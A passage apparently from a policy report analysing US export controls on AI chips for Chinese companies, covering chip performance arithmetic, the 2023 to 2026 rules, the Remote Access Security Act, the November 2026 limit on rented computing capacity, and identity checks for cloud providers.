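| Reading the weights | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for one user | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |

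The chip can read weights from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower step determines its speed. For a single user, the slower step is reading, and the H20 produces about 57 tokens per second while the H100 produces 48. The H20's slower arithmetic doesn't hold it back here because the chip finishes each calculation long before the next weights arrive.

When a chip serves several users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. On these figures, the H20 keeps its lead over the H100 only up to about 44 users. With 200 users, the H20 takes about 95 milliseconds to produce a token for each of them, while the H100 still takes 21.

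Real services also read stored data about each conversation, which favors the H20, and process long prompts, which favors the H100. ChinaTalk's judgment that the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models therefore holds only for some services. In training, the chip processes many thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck and the H20 is much slower.

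The 2023 limit therefore reduced Chinese companies' capacity for training models more than their capacity for running them. Training is also easier to move to a distant data center, so a company could keep its own H20s in China to serve its users and rent H100s abroad to train its next model.

### The disputed words "for an entity"

The October 2023 rule contained the provision that later caused the most argument about renting. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. In response, it required a license if the exporter knew that the chips were "for an entity" covered by the headquarters test, even if shipments to the destination country otherwise needed no license.

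The rules did not require a license for every buyer in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, so a Malaysian company could order H100s for its own data center. If it ordered them because a company in Beijing had agreed to rent them all for three years, one could argue that the chips were for the Malaysian company, which would own them, or for the Chinese company, which would use them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) explanation mostly supports the narrow reading, under which only ownership counts. It described Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located outside China. When a commenter warned that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers abroad, BIS shared the concern but wrote that it was still evaluating how to respond through regulation. It also asked cloud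 providers what further rules might be needed for customers who train large AI models. These responses suggest that BIS did not believe it had already restricted such rentals.

The broader reading also has support. BIS objected to Chinese companies "accessing" foreign data centers as well as operating them. A related provision covered products "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered entity and listed the end user separately from the purchaser and the consignee. The word "for" would add little to "to" if it covered only the company that takes delivery. A company that rents an entire cluster, built to its order, for most of the hardware's life also looks very much like the end user.

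The two sets of passages are compatible if the rule covered chips ordered for a known Chinese tenant but not ordinary cloud services. BIS could then restrict those chips and still ask for comments on cloud services. But whether a shipment broke the rule would depend on what the exporter knew when it shipped the chips. If a data center found its Chinese tenant a year later, neither it nor its supplier would have broken the rule.

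Lawyers generally treated renting as permitted. Latham & Watkins wrote in March 2026 that the controls did not generally prevent remote access to chips in the United States or in countries where no license requirement applied. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) said more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent it. BIS, however, claimed in November 2026 that the 2023 rule had already covered renting. Between the 2023 rule and that claim, the Commerce Department's main initiative on cloud customers was a January 2024 proposal that US providers verify the identity of foreign customers.

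### 2025: a worldwide rule abandoned and the H20 restricted

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips everywhere through the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, with three new exceptions. The rule combined that requirement with the country quotas and headquarters-based authorizations described earlier. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS wanted buyers who accepted certain security conditions to have access to the large clusters needed for the most advanced models.

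One of the exceptions covered orders that BIS considered small. A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and the order would not count towards its country's quota. Companies headquartered in China could not use the exception. At the rate calculated earlier, 1,700 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in less than six months.

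The rule would have affected renting mainly by limiting how many chips foreign cloud providers could import. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A Chinese customer that trained such a model on rented American chips might therefore have needed a US license to take it home. None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

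By then the US government had tightened the rules on buying. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, the same interconnect bandwidth or an equivalent combination of the two. The new requirement covered memory, which TPP had ignored, and that omission had made the H20 useful. The government set the requirement in a letter to one company rather than publishing a new threshold. In July it promised licenses for the H20, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip and few sales followed.

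Chinese companies could still buy domestic chips, which needed no American permission. ChinaTalk estimates that they had acquired about 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, equivalent to 499,000 H100s, and 600,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 202,000. Including chips from other Chinese makers, the domestic total was about 904,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the 460,000 from legal purchases of foreign chips. A 910C's rated speed is about three quarters of an H100's and five times an H20's, though the earlier caveat about rated speeds applies here too.

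In mid-2025, Chinese companies could therefore buy Chinese chips or rent American ones. The American chips available to rent had improved. Nvidia's B200, which shipped in large numbers during 2025, has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100 and more than three times that of the 910C.

BIS addressed renting in May 2025, on the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, by publishing guidance on chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Under the guidance, a supplier could need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for such a company and that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who helped with the training could also need a license under the same conditions.

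This warned suppliers and cloud providers, but it depended on the same kind of knowledge as the exception in the 2009 opinion. It did not generally require a license to rent chips to a Chinese company. A provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, with no sign of a military connection, was in much the same legal position as before.

### January 2026: case-by-case review of the H200

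On 15 January 2026, BIS reopened a way for Chinese companies to buy American chips far more powerful than the H20. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) introduced the case-by-case review described earlier. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The rule names two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and reads 4,800 gigabytes per second from memory. The MI325X reaches about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, just below both of the rule's limits. BIS appears to have set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 it set a threshold first and Nvidia then designed chips to fit below it.

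Sales to China are also capped at 50% of a product's US shipments, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. This makes it hard to sell another chip made only for China, as the A800 was, because a chip with no US shipments would have a cap of zero. According to the rule's summary, a qualifying chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

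Several conditions protect American buyers and make the exports easier to verify. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay US orders for any of its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for US users. A US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal must test every shipment on US territory, although it may do so by sampling. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so an exporter has to bring them to America before sending them to China.

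Other conditions concern renting:

- The buyer must have procedures to identify its customers and keep out prohibited ones, including military and intelligence users and companies on the US government's Entity List of restricted parties.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud users located in or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the license application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorizes it, and the same condition binds its customers.
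- Neither the buyer nor its customers may give prohibited parties remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

Taken literally, the condition on weights would be a problem for the many Chinese developers who publish theirs, because anyone can download published weights. The rule doesn't mention open publication, so a developer would have to ask BIS.

For the first time, BIS had attached conditions on remote use to licenses for selling these chips to China, but the conditions applied only to chips exported under those licenses. A cloud provider in Shanghai that bought H200s had to disclose the Chinese companies that would rent them, while a provider in Malaysia could buy the same model and rent it to the same companies without telling BIS. The January rule thus gave Chinese companies a possible way to buy the chips, but they still had a reason to rent abroad, which was legal and required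 less disclosure about who would use the chips.

BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. But under case-by-case review an application could be denied, and even an approved license might not lead to a sale. ChinaTalk left orders for the H200 and MI325X out of its count because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators. January 2026 therefore doesn't mark the return of a dependable supply of H200s to Chinese companies. Even with a license, they could buy only the older generation of chips, while they could already rent B200s from providers abroad.

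### The Remote Access Security Act

Three days before BIS published the January rule, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict the renting of computing power. The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority. That law currently covers exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of Americans.

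According to Latham & Watkins, remote access would mean that a foreign person uses an item under US export jurisdiction over a network from a different location. It would count whether the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The secretary of commerce would also have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. US export jurisdiction extends to American products anywhere in the world and to many foreign products made with American technology, so an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center would be covered.

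The bill differs most clearly from existing law on chips that are already installed. When a data center orders new chips, BIS can attach conditions to the shipment, including limits on who will use them. Once the chips are in place, renting them to a new customer involves no shipment, and BIS had advised since 2009 that the service was not an export. The bill would allow BIS to require a license for the rental itself. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor, argued that without such a law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign users train AI models this way. His claim is hard to reconcile with the broad reading of "for an entity", although BIS could have had authority over new shipments but not over chips already in use.

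If the bill passed, it would not stop any rentals until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items were covered, who needed a license and how officials would judge applications. The House text would allow BIS to go well beyond AI chips, or to restrict only a few users. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act*, which McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, indicates more clearly what its sponsors had in mind. According to Latham & Watkins, it mentions training models that could help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction, conduct offensive cyber operations or carry out surveillance that undermines human rights.

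The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month. In March 2026 the bill was pending before the Senate Banking Committee.

In June, two House members proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes one of them, Josh Gottheimer, complaining that China could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

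The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026, when BIS issued its own remote-access rule. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the House had passed the bill and that senators were considering separate proposals on license reviews, chip tracking and aligning allied countries' restrictions.

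## The US limit of November 2026 on rented capacity

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its own limit on renting computing power into force without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

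The rule requires a license for chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. It also covers data centers that start doing so after the chips have arrived. It doesn't make renting computing power to a Chinese company illegal in itself.

### When a supplier needs a license

The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers of advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. A supplier needs the license if it knows that the hardware is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that meet the headquarters test. That test covers Macau and the countries under US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries, along with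 less obvious ones such as Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

Suppose a Japanese data center orders 2,000 H100s and has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The rented chips amount to about 15.8 million TPP, so a supplier that knows of the contract needs a license before shipping. As the law firms describe the trigger, it applies to the data center rather than to the rented chips, so the license would have to cover all 2,000. One large Chinese customer can therefore make a license necessary for all of a provider's new American chips, including those meant for Japanese customers. A provider may turn such a customer away even if the rental would be very profitable.

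US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is small enough. According to Holland & Knight, companies can't rely on that exemption here if they have reason to know that the product will be put to the restricted use.

BIS will judge license applications case by case. In the Federal Register (2026) text of its January rule, by contrast, it kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are. Renting therefore remains easier than owning, even above the new limit. There is one complication. BIS also maintains that the older control of October 2023 already applies if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Together, these provisions give a Chinese-headquartered company the following options in a third country such as Japan:

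| Arrangement | Does the supplier need a license? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| The company owns the chips | Yes, for any number | Presumption of denial |
| It rents up to 12,000,000 TPP and no more than half of the site | No | – |
| It rents more than 12,000,000 TPP but no more than half of the site | Yes | Case by case |
| It rents more than half of the site, in any amount | Yes, on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule | Unsettled |

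The last row matters for small data centers. A customer with 300 H100s is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but it is the main user at a site with 500 chips. At a site with 5,000 chips, the same customer would raise no question under either provision. If BIS's reading stands, Chinese customers have a reason to rent small parts of large, mixed data centers instead of dedicated clusters.

### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP allows

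An H100's TPP is 15,832 before rounding, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, gives a rounder figure of 750 H100s. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the eight-chip server version. This equals 36,000 TPP, so 333 chips reach the limit. A customer could rent 94 eight-chip servers with H100s or 41 with B200s.

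Both clusters have the same total speed at 16 bits, because 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 such operations per second whichever chips supply it. If the cluster sustains 40% of that speed and spends 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, on one training run, it performs

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would need five such clusters, and one of 10^26 would need 43. The answer depends on how well the developer uses the chips and on the precision of its arithmetic:

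| Assumption | FLOP per cluster in 90 days | Clusters for 10^25 FLOP | Clusters for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, 40% of peak | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5 | 43 |
| 16-bit operations, 30% of peak | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6 | 58 |
| 8-bit operations, 40% of peak | 4.7 × 10^24 | 3 | 22 |

The last row shows a side effect of measuring chips in TPP. An 8-bit operation uses up half as much of the limit as a 16-bit one, but thresholds on training compute usually count each as one FLOP. A developer that can train at lower precision therefore gets up to twice as many operations from the same permitted cluster, although sustaining 40% of the higher peak speed is harder.

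A developer could also run one cluster for longer. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak performance, the cluster would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Ten years is too long to be useful in practice, and even after 386 days, competitors would probably have overtaken the model.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 add up to about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used around 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. If they were B200s, that is about seven times the limit. But renting 758 H100s, which is roughly the limit, costs about $15.6 million a year at the one-year contract price of March 2026, so many smaller companies will never come near it.

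WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a license. But the older limit was an annual allowance for chips, so a buyer could have added to its fleet each year, whereas the limit on rented capacity stays at 12,000,000 TPP however long the rental lasts.

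### Which capacity counts together

It isn't entirely clear whose rentals a data center has to add up. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. National Law Review describes access "to or for a company", while WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at the data center.

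Under the first wording, a large site could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, but under WilmerHale's wording, the second such customer would take it over the limit. The difference affects the provider more than the customer. If the limit covers all its Chinese customers combined, the provider has to divide scarce capacity among them and may charge more for it.

Access is also harder to count than installed chips. A cloud provider can give a customer 2,000 chips on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. TPP measures speed, so the natural reading is that Monday's 2,000 chips exceed the limit, even if the customer's monthly average is below it. A limit on chip-hours would also take into account how long the customer used the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that companies use the comment period to comment on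 both the threshold and how BIS adds capacity together.

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones. A provider can't split a cluster between two halls on the same campus, run it as one system and claim two allowances.

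Two sites that don't work together appear to count separately. How much a customer gains from that depends on the work. In a large training run, all the chips adjust the same model, so sites that share a run must exchange their updates. Take a model with 70 billion weights whose updates need two bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, a cluster at the limit needs about 5.6 seconds to process four million tokens. Sending the updates to another site would then take

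- 112 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, so the chips would wait about twenty times as long as they worked, or
- 2.8 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second line, part of which they could spend on the next calculations.

Splitting one run across sites is therefore practical over a fast, dedicated connection, but that connection makes the sites linked. Sites could exchange updates less often, but their copies of the model would then diverge between exchanges, which may make the result worse. It is unclear whether BIS would consider such loosely coordinated sites a unified whole.

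The industry is trying to make long-distance training easier because the largest clusters have outgrown the power and space available at one site, a reason unrelated to export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google designed a network to run a whole campus as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect distant sites. Distance still causes delay, even over optical networks, and the connections need special switches and routers.

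Other work is much easier to split. Two data centers can answer different users' questions without exchanging anything, and a developer can run separate experiments in separate places. Such work takes up most of a leading lab's computing power, as the figures for OpenAI showed. Several unlinked rentals are nearly as good for it as one large one, so the way BIS counts capacity constrains large training runs much more than the rest of a developer's work.

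Splitting between providers is also harder to detect. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, each provider sees a customer below the limit. Tan warned before the rule appeared that developers could spread training over several clusters to hide its total size. The definition of linked data centers does not combine a customer's rentals worldwide, and a provider could hardly apply such a total without knowing what the customer rents from its competitors. BIS would have to collect the figures itself. For individual cases, it gave itself the power to notify a company that specified items need a license for a particular recipient or destination.

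### Parents, minority investors and customers' customers

A Chinese company could also try to rent data center capacity through another company. Using a subsidiary would not help, because the headquarters test follows ownership up to the ultimate parent. But an independent Singapore start-up with no parent company would normally fall outside the test, even if a Chinese investor held a 30% stake, unless that investor controlled it in some other way.

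BIS deals with some of these cases by looking at whom the customer works for. According to the rule's introduction, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer outside the listed countries if it trains AI models for a company covered by the test, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. If the Singapore start-up trained a model for a company in Beijing, its rented capacity would count as if the Beijing company had rented it.

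Taken literally, "providing" models covers a wide range of cases. If a Japanese developer trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to a Chinese carmaker, it's unclear whether all the capacity used for the model would count, or only capacity the developer rented with the carmaker in mind. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download also provides them, in a sense, to Chinese companies. BIS may not have meant to cover either case, but a cautious supplier will want an answer before it ships.

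To keep suppliers from avoiding the rule by not asking, BIS requires them to obtain enough information about the data center's checks on its own customers. This includes whether companies or people connected with the listed countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't provide the information, the shipment can't go ahead. Holland & Knight explains that BIS then presumes the supplier knew of the restricted use, and National Law Review describes such a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

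These checks cover more people than the license requirement does. The start-up's 30% investor would matter for the checks if it had some form of control, but the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Not all law firms distinguish the two. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted customers as those located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled by persons in the listed countries. That description would include a German company's Shanghai office, which the headquarters test excludes.

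An ownership structure does not reduce computing performance, but it involves legal fees and taxes, and owners who want to be truly independent of China also lose control over the business. Tan notes that anonymous shell companies can conceal who really owns a customer. BIS has responded mainly with paperwork requirements, which work best when companies answer truthfully.

Another BIS rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The suspension doesn't affect the headquarters test, which applies to Chinese subsidiaries whether or not BIS has blacklisted their parents.

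### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security and exempted them from the license requirement. Under the definition Holland & Knight quotes, a commercial recommender system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting, narrowing down or recommending what a business offers its users. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

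The two uses of "exclusively" narrow the exemption. A shop's system for sorting products loses the exemption if it also writes product descriptions. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. To use the exemption, a Chinese company would have to keep its recommender systems on separate capacity and perhaps give up features that combine ranking with a chatbot.

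Relabelling is still easy, because the same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon without any hardware changes. Some of the companies most likely to use the exemption do both kinds of work. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

A provider could look for signs of a false label. Training a large language model usually keeps a cluster busy for weeks in a regular pattern, while a recommender serves a stream of short requests. But recommenders also need training, and some use designs similar to those of chatbot models. Tan adds that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, although they are technically able to. Without monitoring, the exemption depends on what the customer declares and what the exporter reports.

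### Chips already in place

Most chips that Chinese companies were renting in November 2026 had reached the data centers before the rule existed. BIS treats a later change from a permitted to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even if the chips do not move. For example, a data center in Thailand that has rented all its H100s to Thai banks would need a license to offer 1,000 of them to a company in Hangzhou.

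The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Foreign data centers run by US companies are not exempt. A supplier that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one, so a buyer can't easily claim not to have known about the limit.

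Data centers that were already above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". On this wording, applying by that date isn't enough, so a provider depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition period. Many contracts may not give the provider the right to demand the information it now needs about who owns its customers.

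The threatened penalty is also unusual. Export rules normally forbid an act and punish those who commit it, but here BIS threatens to withhold future chips from a data center that continues an existing service. A provider that wants to expand would find this threat severe, because it would lose access to each new generation of American hardware, while one that has all the chips it wants has much less to lose, at least until those chips become outdated.

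### Separate licenses for five countries

The rule also requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This applies whatever the customer's capacity, even to a data center that serves only local hospitals. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Department can add others. A&O Shearman treats this license requirement as separate from the limit on renting.

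Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with a US ultimate parent, are exempt if the parties meet monthly reporting requirements. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the supplier must report, while Katten says the US-headquartered recipient must. Holland & Knight, unlike the other firms, also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

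The exemption changes who can supply rented capacity in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian provider needs a license for every new chip order, even if it has no Chinese customers. An American cloud company nearby can import the same chips without that license and then rent up to 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Chinese customers looking for small rentals in the region may therefore turn to American providers. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about possible restrictions on the data centers that US companies run abroad.

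BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, stricter license requirements or blacklisting of the companies involved. Similar data centers in other countries need no destination license for now, unless those countries were already subject to one. A provider could move its next project from Malaysia to a country without the license requirement, but the limit on Chinese customers would still apply there.

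### Data centers in the United States

The limit covers chips in data centers "wherever located", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but only an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad triggers it. A sale by Nvidia to a data center in Texas is none of these. Tan explained in May 2026 that BIS has few means to restrict remote access to US data centers, because sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even if the buyer has a foreign parent.

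Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying to operators of chips at data centers outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention through data centers in third countries. On this reading, a company in Shanghai that may rent at most 758 H100s from a provider's Singapore site could rent 10,000 from the same provider in Virginia without exceeding the limit.

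Taking the finished model home would probably not require a license either, because BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced limit on exporting model weights. The older restrictions concerning weapons programs and military intelligence still apply.

Moving to the United States causes few technical problems, because training works well at a distance, as explained earlier, and American data centers have the largest and newest clusters. The drawbacks are political and legal. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan thinks that Chinese companies have preferred third countries for this reason. A US provider would also have to cut off a customer at once if ordered to, and Chinese data-transfer rules may keep some data out of the United States.

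Before the rule, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. This was an inference rather than an observation, but it is plausible. In the cost model, the rule adds a large cost to capacity rented abroad and almost none to capacity rented in the United States, so at least some companies would probably move. Some in Washington might welcome the shift, since American agencies can observe and interrupt work in Virginia more easily than work in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act would have allowed BIS to cover both foreign and American data centers.

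### Whether BIS had the authority

Lawyers disagree about whether the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate the future use of chips that are already abroad, as the rule would do. They also disagree about whether BIS can treat some rentals since October 2023 as violations.

BIS's authority over new shipments is the least controversial part. Even before the rule, Tan wrote that BIS could restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports but had chosen not to. Conditions based on how the buyer will use the chips are an ordinary kind of export control.

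Changes of use at existing data centers are a harder case. BIS can point out that its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without moving. Critics can answer that the provider still owns and operates the chip after signing a new customer, and that BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity is a service outside the rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows that advice but does not entirely overturn it.

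The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. A data center that continues an existing rental neither ships anything nor changes how its chips are used. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would provide an exception to. That may explain why BIS threatened future export restrictions instead of penalties for continuing the service.

WilmerHale also objects that BIS had argued for the passage of the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access. The outgoing Congress likewise described the bill as an expansion of statutory authority. This history weakens BIS's position but isn't conclusive. An agency can ask for clearer powers while believing it already has some of them, and the bill would also have given BIS power over US data centers, which the rule doesn't cover.

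In the introduction to the rule, BIS writes that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments with that entity as the recipient or end user. According to the passage that Holland & Knight quotes, the control also covered cases in which the Chinese company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they violated the control.

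BIS's claim concerns data centers built or run mainly for one Chinese customer. The words "for an entity" in the 2023 text also fit these cases best, as discussed earlier. A provider that rented 5% of its capacity to a Chinese company falls outside the passage. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) therefore overstates the claim when it mocks it as a retroactive ban on providing computing services to China. If the 2023 control had covered every rental, BIS would hardly have needed a new rule with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

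The objection is stronger on fair warning. The words "for an entity" contain no percentage, and a supplier in 2024 had no way to know that 51% of a site's capacity would count and 49% would not. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that it was still considering how to regulate Chinese companies' use of rented computers. In 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and a National Law Review article interpreted this as covering the restrictions on models that would have limited such services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments significant but contestable.

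BIS issued the rule, but the press release describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

This uncertainty makes it hard for a provider with a large Chinese tenant to decide whether to report a cluster from 2024. By reporting it, the provider concedes a reading of the law that a court might reject. If it stays silent and BIS's reading prevails, it loses the credit that agencies usually give for coming forward. The provider may also need BIS's approval at the same time, and the 90-day license application requires it to describe the rental that BIS might consider a violation.

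## Identity checks and reporting duties on cloud providers

Cloud providers need each customer's name and means of payment, and they usually record which chips each account used and for how long to calculate the bill. When a company runs its own chips in its own building, no outside firm needs to keep such records. Governments that want to know who is training large AI models have therefore often turned to cloud providers. But a duty that applies only to providers raises the cost of renting without raising the cost of owning, which gives some users a reason to buy their own chips.

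### What a provider can see

Billing records are enough to put an upper limit on a customer's training. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days uses 2.16 million chip-hours. Even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout, they could perform at most

2.16 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

at 16-bit precision. The provider can therefore rule out a 16-bit training run of 10^25 FLOP on that cluster without looking at the customer's code or data. At 8 bits the upper limit doubles to about 1.5 × 10^25, so the provider would also need to know the precision. And the records don't show whether the customer spent those hours on one model or on fifty small experiments.

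Outsiders see less as a company takes over more of the hardware and the building:

| Arrangement | Outside firm | What it routinely sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud access | Cloud provider | Account holder, payments, type and number of chips, hours of use |
| Own chips in another firm's building (colocation) | Operator of the building | Tenant, floor space, electricity use |
| Own chips in own building | Chip seller and electricity supplier | The purchase and total electricity use |

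If the account holder is a reseller, the provider may not know who is using the chips. Colocation has the same problem. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) points out that colocation operators may know little about the ultimate users.

### The case for regulating through providers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banks, which must establish who their clients are. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can later limit a customer's computing or suspend the account. Egan and Heim expected providers' records to give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI and to allow more targeted export controls. They wanted the duties to start at a threshold, which the government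 would keep adjusting so that the rules covered frontier developers and spared most other customers.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that, besides keeping records, providers could help protect AI systems, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They thought providers already had most of the non-confidential information they would need to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much computing it used.

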